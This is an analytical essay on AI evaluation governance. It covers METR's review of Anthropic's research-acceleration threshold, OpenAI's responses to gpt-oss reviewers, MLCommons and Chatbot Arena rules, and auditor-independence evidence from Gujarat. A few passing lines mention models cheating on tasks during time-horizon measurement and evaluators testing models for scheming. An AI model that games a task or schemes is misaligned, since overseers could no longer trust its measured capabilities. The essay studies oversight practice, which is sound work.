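Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that by August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and saw signs that automated research was accelerating. METR reviewed Anthropic's section on automated research while working on its separate assessment of the company's acceleration. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

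The threshold is probably the one in Anthropic's safety policy that Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. It requires that Anthropic observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and that the automation of research be a plausible cause.

Anthropic publicly claimed that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", which sounded more definite than the private version of the report, where its central estimate was just below two. Brinsa adds that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that it also wrote "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative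 than "less than two".

METR is right about that. If an estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3, the true figure could easily be 1.7 or 2.3, and the chance that it was above 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high would lower this chance somewhat, but "not yet" suggests a chance much closer to zero. The public wording was literally true of the company's best estimate, but it left out the uncertainty, which readers most need when an estimate is close to a threshold. This is especially true of an early warning threshold, which is meant to make people act before they are sure.

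Anthropic's position has changed since then, but the company has not directly answered METR on this point. According to Cotra, it said in a securities filing the week METR published its review that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the letter to Parliament a month later, White broadly accepted METR's findings that the pace had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main cause, but did not mention the threshold.

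Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted report, reads the two findings together as showing that Anthropic has crossed the line. Anthropic might be able to accept both findings and still disagree, because METR compared the current pace with an average over March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. If a company's models had improved by 10 points a year on average and by 12 in their best sustained period, a current pace of 20 would be twice the average but only 1.67 times the best. Anthropic could settle whether this applies to its models by publishing its baseline. Even then, METR's claim was about July and the letter was about a report on October, so agreement on the later date would leave the original dispute open.

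### OpenAI's record of recommendations

After outsiders criticised its test of how dangerous gpt-oss could become through retraining, OpenAI published an account of how it had responded to their advice. OpenAI says it spent several weeks sharing test records and collecting structured recommendations, then recorded which ones it adopted and explained why it declined others.

The model card that OpenAI published with gpt-oss in August 2025 describes how the company responded to its reviewers. The reviewers, who included METR and SecureBio, made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. For instance, it added training data on fixing failed laboratory procedures and built a new test of that skill with questions the model could not have seen before. It also updated a virology test and explained its assumptions about what an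 attacker could afford.

OpenAI gave a reason for declining each of the other three urgent recommendations:

- The reviewers wanted the model to have several tries at every task, with the best attempt counting. OpenAI did this for some tests but thought that doing it for all of them would cost a lot and reveal little more about the risk.
- They suggested dropping ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory troubleshooting, partly because its questions might have leaked into the training data. OpenAI accepted the concern but kept the test, since few others had a clear threshold. It disclosed the problem, changed the format and relied on the new test as well.
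- They wanted OpenAI to measure refusals or add tests that would not provoke them, because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. OpenAI replied that refusals were already close to zero after retraining, and reported the rates.

These answers are useful because a reader can disagree with them. A reader might accept the answer on refusals because it rests on a measurement, but doubt the one on repeated attempts because it rests on a prediction that the extra work would show little. METR's reviews of Anthropic contain better criticism but no comparable answers from Anthropic.

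The record has its own bias, however, because OpenAI wrote both the public summary of each recommendation and the response to it. "Acted on" can mean anything from building a new test to clarifying a paragraph. The card also doesn't go through the eight less urgent recommendations that OpenAI declined. They may have been trivial, but the only evidence for that is that the reviewers ranked them as less urgent.

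### How government auditors handle replies

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sends the audited agency a draft report and invites comments. When the agency replies in writing, the GAO normally prints the letter in an appendix, often with numbered notes in the margin that match the GAO's responses. In the main text, it summarises the comments and explains whether they changed its view.

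The GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book, sets out what auditors should do when an audited agency disputes their findings. They should weigh the objection, change the report if the evidence supports it, and otherwise explain why they disagree. If the agency does not comment within a reasonable time, they can publish anyway and tell readers that it did not comment, so an agency cannot delay a report by staying silent.

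Under this procedure, Anthropic would have had to decide what to write about each of METR's seven remaining criticisms, and METR would have had to answer. This would have taken little extra work, because the company had already discussed the draft with METR for weeks. It would also have revealed little confidential information, because most of the seven criticisms concern the design of a survey. Where a reply depended on confidential evidence, Anthropic could at least have written that it disagreed and that its reasons were confidential.

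The GAO also lists its recommendations online and records whether the agency has carried them out, so readers can check years later whether the agency kept its promises. A developer could easily adopt this practice. The GAO's position is harder to copy because the GAO has a legal right to agencies' records, and an agency that dislikes a report cannot choose a different auditor the next year. An evaluator that publishes a sharp rebuttal of a developer's reply may risk losing its next engagement.

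### Agreeing on a test in advance

A written reply comes after both sides have taken positions. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and state beforehand what each expects it to show, often with a neutral colleague as referee. This makes it harder for the side whose prediction fails to dismiss the test as unfair.

In the 1980s, the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez planned joint experiments to resolve a disagreement, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator. Erez had found that people perform better when they help set their own goals, while Latham had found that it makes no difference. They traced most of the conflict to how they had assigned goals, which Erez had done curtly and Latham had done with an explanation of the reasons. People given a reason did about as well as people who had helped set the goal. The researchers might never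 have discovered this by exchanging replies in a journal.

METR's recommendations to Anthropic after the February report read like the start of an agreement on how to conduct and interpret such a survey. METR wanted a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or a way for respondents to choose their own percentage. The two organisations could also have agreed in advance how to interpret the answers. For example, they might have agreed that Anthropic could rule out the danger only if at least 27 of 30 respondents put the chance below 5%. Anthropic would then have had no reason to go back to the people with awkward answers, and METR could not have demanded a stricter standard after seeing the results.

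METR also recommended that Anthropic report other indicators, such as how efficient its algorithms were becoming. By the autumn Anthropic was sharing evidence of that kind with METR but not with the public. It also withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A joint test can therefore settle a dispute between a developer and an evaluator while leaving everyone else unable to check the result.

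Time is another obstacle. Academic opponents may spend years on a joint study, while a developer may release several models in a year. The method best suits recurring questions, such as how to measure the pace of research, because the two sides can reuse the same test.

### Evidence that these methods work

Nobody appears to have compared evaluations of AI developers with and without a right of reply, so the evidence comes from individual cases. That evidence is reasonably good for corrections of fact and method. The reviewers of gpt-oss got OpenAI to add a better test, and Anthropic's comments on METR's October review led Jurkovic and colleagues to improve their own method. It is not clear that the final conclusion became more accurate in either case, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any of their conclusions.

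The GAO reports that agencies carry out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations within four years. This suggests that public criticism can change what organisations do when the critic follows up. It is weaker evidence that printing the agencies' replies helps, because the agencies also answer to Congress, which controls their budgets.

Adversarial collaborations have a mixed record. The Cogitate Consortium tested two rival theories of consciousness on 256 people, using predictions that supporters of each theory had accepted in advance. Its results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither camp gave up its theory. The collaboration was still useful because scientists learned where each theory had failed.

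An attempt closer to AI safety produced even less agreement. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical, and had them discuss the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 for weeks. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptical group's rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The two groups disagreed mostly about the distant future, which no test could settle in the meantime. Disputes over an evaluation are often narrower, and two opponents can find out whether a survey's lowest option is too broad or whether a filter stops nine attempts out of 12.

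### What a reader needs

A reader following a dispute needs the developer's original wording, because developers revise reports and criticism of a deleted sentence looks mistaken. The reader also needs the criticism, which has to be specific enough to answer, and the reply, which shows whether the developer has a reason for its position or only a preference. The reader then needs to know what changed, since a developer can promise a correction without making it, or correct the wording without fixing the problem. Someone also has to state what is still in dispute, or readers will tend to assume that a published reply settled the matter.

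| | February report (Anthropic and METR) | August report (Anthropic and METR) | gpt-oss (OpenAI and its reviewers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim | Public | Public wording, plus parts of the private version | Public |
| Criticism | Public and itemised | Public, with redactions | In OpenAI's summary |
| Reply | A few remarks that METR quotes | Later statements that do not address July | Reasons for three of 11 refusals |
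| What changed | Two edits that METR expected | A later statement that the threshold may be near | Listed by OpenAI |
| Still disputed | Seven criticisms | Whether the models had crossed the threshold by July | Not stated in OpenAI's record |

It makes sense for the evaluator to keep the first two items and the developer the next two. Both have an interest in how the last item is worded, because a developer would like to call a dispute closed once it has replied, and an evaluator may be reluctant to admit that a reply has answered its criticism. They could write the last item jointly, or each could add its own sentence where they disagree on the wording.

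## Bodies in which developers sit with auditors and researchers

If many organisations, rather than just one developer and one evaluator, agree on a test in advance, they can also use it to compare companies. Writing such tests is one purpose of mixed bodies, whose members include developers as well as auditors or researchers. The main worry is capture, in which the companies a body is supposed to check end up steering it.

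The consortium MLCommons is the best-known body in AI safety testing that brings together developers, auditors and researchers. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists contributors to the consortium's AILuminate tests from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as from AVERI, the accountancy firm Deloitte, the nonprofit SaferAI and more than twenty universities. AILuminate sends a chatbot prompts in 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice, and grades it by how often it gives an unacceptable answer.

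### The case for developer members

The argument for giving developers a seat has three premises:

1. Developers have expertise that a good test needs.
2. They control access to the models.
3. A test changes little unless developers adopt it.

Developers have relevant knowledge, such as how their filters and models work together and how test prompts can slip into training data. But they also know which tests their models would pass. The first version of AILuminate used only single prompts, although a user might get dangerous help over a long conversation. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILuminate* that single prompts allow a precise assessment, and they list long conversations among the things the test leaves out. There is no sign that developers chose this scope to get better grades, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if they had.

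MLCommons responds to this worry in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, stating that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation, anyone can help define the tests, and several outside suppliers write the prompts. It keeps the official prompts hidden and withholds the data that trained its grading software even from its own members. These precautions make it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but they are less useful if the working group has chosen the wrong things to test.

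Whether the second premise holds depends on the test. AILuminate needs only black-box access, so MLCommons does not ask for a developer's code. But the Frontier Model Forum explains that an assessor repeating a developer's own test may need a nearly identical version of the model and complete records of the procedure, including the exact prompts. Google's cooperation was also essential to the double-blind pilot that used MLCommons prompts.

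The objection to giving developers a seat is that they control access and can threaten to withdraw it when a decision goes against them. Defenders of mixed bodies can reply that a developer could make the same threat without a seat, and that people are more likely to notice a company leaving a consortium than declining a contract. The second point is true if the body announces why the company left. Even so, a developer can grant access under a contract without getting a vote.

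The best argument for giving developers a real say in decisions is that companies may ignore rules they had no part in writing. MLCommons (2026) is planning a risk label, based on its test results, for people who buy AI systems. Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and the accountancy firm KPMG back the programme. A label that large vendors accept will probably spread faster than one they oppose, but vendors will most readily accept a label that makes their products look good.

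AILuminate shows how much a safety grade can depend on the standard a body chooses. The benchmark compares a chatbot with a reference system built from some of the safest small models that anyone can download. A chatbot gets "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as the reference. If the reference gave 240 such answers to the 12,000 official prompts in one language, a chatbot that gave 350 would still be "Good". If the reference gave 600, a chatbot could give 900 and get the same grade. MLCommons describes "Good" in one place as a competitive level of safety and in another as the minimum acceptable level. These claims differ because a model can be as safe as its competitors when none of them is safe enough.

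A relative scale shows why competition among developers is only a partial safeguard. Each company will object to a test that favours a rival, but all of them can benefit from a lower pass mark. The scale isn't evidence of capture, since it becomes stricter as the reference models improve and its "Excellent" grade has a fixed limit of 0.1%.

Auditors also have their own interests. KPMG, for example, sells assurance, so it may gain from a standard that companies need professional help to meet. Including auditors alongside developers therefore does not guarantee that anyone represents the public.

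### Membership, money and votes

Any organisation can join MLCommons, but dues and voting rights depend on its type and size. MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists dues of $90,000 a year for a company with at least 500 staff, plus the same amount on joining. A company with 10 to 499 staff pays $18,000 a year and $18,000 to join. Companies of both sizes get a vote, and academics get one free. Nonprofits and government bodies with ten or more staff generally pay as much as companies of the same size but cannot vote. A nonprofit evaluator with 50 staff would thus pay $36,000 in its first year, the same as a commercial auditor of that size, without getting the auditor's vote. MLCommons announced an increase for June 2025, so these amounts may be out of date.

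This matters less for the design of AILuminate, because people can join its working group without being members. Ghosh and colleagues report that the group chose the hazards and made other design decisions by consensus, while MLCommons contractors handled most business matters. The group's three chairs came from Google, Stanford and Eindhoven University of Technology. Votes matter more in running the consortium. According to MLCommons' *Join Our Community*, representatives of voting members can stand and vote in elections. The board balances academics, small companies and large companies, but it reserves no places for nonprofits or people who use AI products.

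MLCommons also runs MLPerf, an older family of tests that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. These tests have nothing to do with safety, but they show what happens when competitors judge one another's results. Under the 2024 rules of MLCommons, a round works as follows:

1. Companies submit their results and code. All the submitters can then see one another's work, while the public sees nothing.
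2. Each company reviews at least one other submission. If it objects, it must identify the offending lines of code and the rule they break.
3. A review committee tries to reach "grudging consensus". If it fails, the submitters vote, with one vote per company, and a simple majority decides between two options. The chairs vote only to break a tie.
4. Companies fix their submissions or withdraw them.
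5. MLCommons publishes the remaining results together.

MLCommons lets a company vote on objections to its own submission, and defends this as a "balance of interests" because the company's competitors also vote. The defence is reasonable for a speed test, where a chip maker may lose sales if a rival's inflated result is accepted. It would be much weaker for a vote on how many dangerous answers a chatbot may give.

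| | AILuminate | MLPerf |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Anyone may join the working group | Members and approved test partners may submit results |
| Who pays | MLCommons members, through dues, and sponsors | MLCommons members, through dues |
| Who decides | The working group, by consensus, on design | The submitters, by majority if they cannot agree |
| Who sees unpublished results | The tested developer gets a grade report but cannot see the official prompts its model failed | All submitters and the review committee |
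| Who may object publicly | Anyone may criticise the test, but nobody may publish unofficial results | Outsiders may publish results marked "unverified"; committee votes stay secret |

The MLPerf rules in the last row limit dissent. An outvoted submitter cannot tell the public how the committee voted or what its members argued. Like any member, it can object again after publication. At least four MLPerf chairs then screen the objection and may appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest, but the investigator's report is also confidential.

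AILuminate restricts outsiders more. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish unofficial results, including results from the 12,000 practice prompts it makes available in each language. Readers have good reason to distrust high scores on those prompts, because a developer may have trained its model on them, but low scores are harder to dismiss. Buyers would want to know if an academic found that a chatbot with a "Good" grade failed badly on the practice prompts.

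MLPerf is less restrictive. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* let outsiders publish their own results two weeks after the official ones, as long as they label them "unverified". In one of NIST's AI evaluation challenges, participants could publish their own results but could not advertise their rankings. This rule prevents misleading marketing without stopping researchers from publishing.

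NIST also has a mixed consortium. Its founding list included Meta, Microsoft, METR, MLCommons and several universities, as well as the civil-rights centre of the Leadership Conference Education Fund (NIST, 2024). A later list from NIST includes the National Fair Housing Alliance and the New York Public Library. These groups can raise harms that engineers might overlook. But the lists give only names, not fees, voting rules, or terms for unpublished results and dissent, so they do not show that the smaller members have any influence.

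The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, has only developers as members. Its report on outside assessments describes what members do or have considered doing, but does not prescribe standards or set out rules for the Forum's own fees, votes or dissents. Members of such a body can speak frankly about shared problems, and the report contains sensible advice, such as having assessors review a test early enough to change it.

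An auditor would probably have challenged parts of the report. The Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and leaves protocols for sharing their findings to future work. In a passage on open-ended assessment by third parties, it accepts assessors from inside the company if they are sufficiently independent of the teams whose work they check, although such assessors are not third parties. Readers know that developers wrote the report and can take that into account. They might be less careful with the same passage in a report from a mixed body, whose name would suggest that auditors and researchers had agreed to it.

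### Nine members and a stricter limit

Suppose a mixed body has four developers, two auditors and three academics. A model passes the body's safety test if it gives forbidden help in no more than 4% of attempts. The auditors and academics want to lower the limit to 1%. The developers' models give such help in about 2% of attempts, and all four developers oppose the change.

If the body decides by consensus, every member has a veto, so a single developer could keep the limit at 4%. Under a two-thirds rule, the proposal needs six votes, so the four developers can block it if they all vote against it. Under a simple majority rule, the five supporters have enough votes to lower the limit to 1%.

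However, a majority of one is easily lost. If each of the five supporters has a 90% chance of voting for the change, independently of the others, the chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The developers need to win over only one of them, who might be an auditor who hopes to be hired by them. Under MLPerf's voting rule, the developers would decide alone, because auditors and academics do not submit models and so would have no vote.

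A body can publish dissents, meaning statements in which members explain why they disagreed with the decision. Their value depends on the voting rule.

| Rule | Result | What readers know without dissents | What published dissents add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Limit stays at 4% | The body made no change | Five members wanted 1%, and the developers blocked it |
| Two-thirds | Limit stays at 4% | The proposal failed | A majority supported it, and every opponent was a developer |
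| Simple majority | Limit falls to 1% | The proposal passed | The developers' reasons for opposing it |

Published dissents matter most when a body decides by consensus. Without them, readers may assume that nobody wanted a new rule when the body does not adopt one. Consensus can also produce a weak compromise, such as a limit of 3%, that the body then presents as the view of all nine members. A short statement from the academics would correct that impression.

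The developers' reasons may be worth reading too. Suppose the test makes 200 attempts, so a model meets the new limit if it fails at most twice. A model with a true failure rate of 0.8% should pass, but it has about a 22% chance of failing the test by chance. The developers could fairly ask for a longer test. If the body publishes only the result, a regulator that wants to adopt the new limit may never learn of this problem.

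Members may speak less freely if they expect their disagreements to be made public. The body could reduce this risk by keeping its discussions private and publishing only the final votes and signed reasons. Members could leave confidential details out of their reasons and still reveal how they voted.

The developers' power also depends on whether the default is to publish. The four developers can suppress a critical report if publishing it takes a two-thirds majority of the nine members, but they need two more votes if the report comes out unless two-thirds vote to withhold it. MLPerf uses the second kind of default in one respect, since excluding a submission as deceptive takes two-thirds of the submitters.

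### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Developers can also gain an advantage without voting on anything. Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as an academic project, lets visitors type a prompt and choose between answers from two anonymous models. It ranks models by these choices. The Arena tests what users like rather than safety, but by 2025 it had become the standard public ranking of chatbots. A high ranking was valuable to developers, and the Arena's operator, LMArena, relied on them to supply models.

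*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) uses data from about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Most of the data was public, but some came from battles LMArena had shared with Cohere, a developer that competes on the Arena. The researchers also collected 5,800 battles from the website between January and March 2025, asking models to identify themselves. They ran simulations and submitted several private versions of Cohere's models to see how much a developer gains from repeated attempts.

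"The Leaderboard Illusion" reported that a few companies, notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, had tested many models privately on LMArena. LMArena did not require a company to publish all the scores, so it could release its best version and drop the rest. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

This could distort a ranking. If all 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. With three versions, the most that Singh and colleagues would let a company test at once, the average error is about 8 points. This error disappears if LMArena scores the released version only on new votes. But some versions may also please the Arena's visitors more than others, and a company that picks the best of 27 keeps that advantage.

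The second finding was that Arena data was unevenly distributed. Developers can use the prompts and votes from their models' battles to improve those models. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that the data is valuable, but not how many places a model would gain on the Arena itself.

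Third, Singh and colleagues found that LMArena had quietly retired 205 of the 243 public models, although its official list of retired models named only 47. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source. The researchers argue that this made the rankings less reliable as well as less fair, because removing models can violate the assumptions behind the scoring method.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, and they disclosed that the study began when one of its models seemed to be getting too few battles. Their stake is a reason to check the numbers, but Cohere noticed the problem because it was losing from it, which supports MLPerf's idea that competitors will police one another. Researchers from Princeton, Stanford, MIT and other institutions also co-wrote the paper, which made it harder to dismiss as a competitor's complaint.

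LMArena disputed the paper when it came out. It replied that every developer was free to submit models, and that one company choosing to test more did not mean another was treated unfairly. It called the simulations flawed and refused to publish scores for unreleased models, which outsiders could not test. It also disputed the paper's figure of about 9% for open-source models, saying that open models accounted for about two-fifths of the battles by its own count. Much of that disagreement is over definitions, because the 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the paper's total to 38.6%.

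In December 2024, after Cohere's first questions, LMArena published a policy that promised to show models at a consistent rate, but Singh and colleagues continued to see large differences in the rates. In April 2025, shortly before the paper appeared, LMArena tightened its policies because Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 that differed from the public release. After the paper appeared, LMArena said it would develop a new way of choosing which models to show.

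The two sides still disagreed about how much private testing had inflated scores and whether companies should be able to keep the results of those tests private. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites the paper as evidence of systematic distortion and concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. LMArena could answer part of the criticism by stating beside each ranked model how many versions its developer had tested, which would not reveal any unreleased model's score.

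Mixed bodies could use the same remedy. MLPerf submitters receive a summary of everyone's results half an hour after the submission deadline, and can still withdraw their own more than two weeks later. If 12 companies enter and the slowest three withdraw, the public sees a ranking of nine and may never learn that the others entered. MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, could publish the number of withdrawals without naming the companies.

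AILuminate also allows private practice, but its official grade comes from hidden prompts, so a developer cannot simply publish its best score from practice runs. In 2025 MLCommons announced that it would give developers notice and a practice test before including their systems. This lets them prepare, while MLCommons decides which systems the benchmark covers. For the first release, it had chosen companies by public interest, worked with them to pick the models, and offered sponsors the option of appearing in the results. Sponsorship could therefore affect which companies appeared, even if it did not affect their grades.

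## Independence from the company under evaluation

A developer can influence an evaluator by paying it, choosing it, ending its access or offering its staff jobs, and people at the two organisations may be friends. People who ask whether an evaluator is independent usually want to know who pays it, but an evaluator can be free of one of these influences and exposed to the rest.

METR took no money for evaluating Claude Mythos 5.1, but most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests itself, over ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. An accounting firm has roughly the opposite arrangement, in which its client chooses and pays it but the law restricts personal ties between the accountants and the people whose books they check.

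Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators of unreleased models can be only partly independent operationally, because they need the developer to give them access to the models.

### Past employers, future employers and friends

AEF-1, the evaluators' shared standard, includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses people who have just left the developer or may be about to join it. One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, and readers know about the talks only because METR disclosed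 more than the question covered. Another METR researcher had left OpenAI before working on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist does not mention this.

Scientific journals ask authors to disclose competing interests. *PNAS*, for instance, considers a competing interest relevant if it arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. Evaluators could disclose past jobs with the developer in the same way. This would be a small burden and, unlike a four-year ban on former employees, would not exclude many of the few people who understand these models well. A pending job offer is more worrying than an old job because the developer can still withdraw it, so someone who is negotiating with the developer should probably leave the evaluation.

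An evaluator's ties to a competitor matter too. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire became one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, it owns part of an organisation that examines its main rival from the inside. Bak-Coleman reads AEF-1 as requiring Goodfire to disclose such a stake but not as forbidding the arrangement. Bak-Coleman also acknowledges that nothing public shows whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines. A panellist with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

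A checklist cannot cover every friendship that might create a conflict of interest. METR's policy, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), is to write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a good question, but METR has to imagine the outsider's answer, and it has a stake in that answer.

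### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such arrangements change what auditors report comes from India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who visited three times a year and reported their measurements to the state regulator. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the cost of taking all the measurements properly, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

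Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment they ran with the regulator. They took 473 factories, picked about half at random, and changed the system for that half over two years:

1. A lottery assigned each factory its auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
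3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

In the factories that kept the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely put the factory within the legal limit, often just under it. The reform reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest firms.

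A separate survey, about six months after the last audit visits, also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They risked the most from an accurate report, because the regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far over the limit.

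The old system already had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors could lose their certificates for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. A conflict-of-interest policy or a rotation rule may therefore not be enough while the company still chooses and pays its evaluator.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed, though they have some weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They expect the effect of each change to depend on the others. Without repeat measurements, for instance, an auditor could accept both the higher fee and a bribe. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

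AI evaluation differs from pollution auditing in three relevant ways. Two competent chemists who sample the same waste pipe should get similar numbers, but two honest AI evaluators could disagree widely. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed more than twentyfold depending on how it counted cheating. A bonus for agreement might therefore reward evaluators only for using the same method. The lottery also needed many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, whereas few organisations can test an AI model for scheming or knowledge of viruses. Finally, a bad report on an AI model seldom leads to a penalty as severe as cutting off a plant's electricity.

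The repeat measurements would be the easiest practice to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model, without telling the first evaluator which ones. This would expose careless or invented results even if experts disagreed about what they meant.

### Ways to pay an evaluator

Letting the developer choose its evaluator can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each of five evaluators has an 80% chance of noticing a serious flaw in a model, and their mistakes are independent. An evaluator picked by lottery has a 20% chance of missing the flaw. If the developer can consult all five and hire the one that seems to view the model most favorably, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

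METR tries to remove the financial part of this problem by refusing payment for its evaluations. It does accept access and free tokens for using models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. AVERI, which ran the double-blind test of Gemini, has a similar policy. According to MINT, it takes no cash from leading AI companies or their executives but accepts credits for using models from six companies, including Google DeepMind. Credits are less tempting than cash because they can't pay salaries, but an evaluator that lost them would have to buy the same service or do less work.

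Refusing cash also makes it hard to grow. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a much larger arrangement with the consultancy Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its staff will try to make models misbehave, assess whether models pursue the aims their developer intended, and test safeguards.

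Anthropic is paying Accenture for the evaluations. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but Accenture would have a conflict of interest even if somebody else paid. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help large organisations adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe, Accenture might have to explain to its own clients why it had recommended the product. In Accenture's favour, a consultancy with many other customers can survive losing one evaluation contract more easily than a small specialist can.

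AVERI's Miles Brundage has suggested two other ways to pay for audits on a large scale. One is a common fund that developers pay into. If six contributed equally, a developer angry about a report could withdraw only a sixth of the money, but if the same six ran the fund, they could agree to hire lenient auditors. The other is a rule that "auditees can pay but not select" the auditor. The Gujarat results offer some support for taking selection away from the company, but they don't test this rule, because the researchers' fund paid the auditors. According to MINT, Brundage is most confident that an explicit policy is better than drifting into dependence on clients' money and lax standards, and he cites financial auditing as a warning.

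| Model | Who pays | Who selects | What could still bias the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Donors and grant-makers, with free model use from Anthropic | Anthropic | Fear of losing access; personal ties; donors' interests |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, alongside Accenture's own investment | Anthropic | Fees; Accenture's business helping clients use Claude |
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Fear of losing the client; fees too low for honest work |
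| Gujarat, reformed system | A fund raised by researchers | A lottery | Bribes, if repeat measurements fail to deter them |
| Pooled industry funding | Developers together | Whoever runs the pool | A shared preference for leniency |
| Company pays but cannot choose | The developer | An outside body | Pressure through access, or on the body that selects |

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A company can also pay for the test itself. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, created to measure how good AI models are at mathematics. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, while models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%. It later emerged that OpenAI had funded the test (Fortune, 2025).

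Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI, which commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions, apart from a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, which gave it more freedom to publish than many evaluators have. But it could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, and it also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. Epoch AI asked for permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only before the o3 announcement the following month.

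Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems did not know that OpenAI was paying for them. Epoch AI's contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have done so more systematically. The complaint became public through a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. In response, Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, wrote that openness with contributors should have been a "non-negotiable part" of the agreement. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had promised, though only verbally, not to train its models on the problems.

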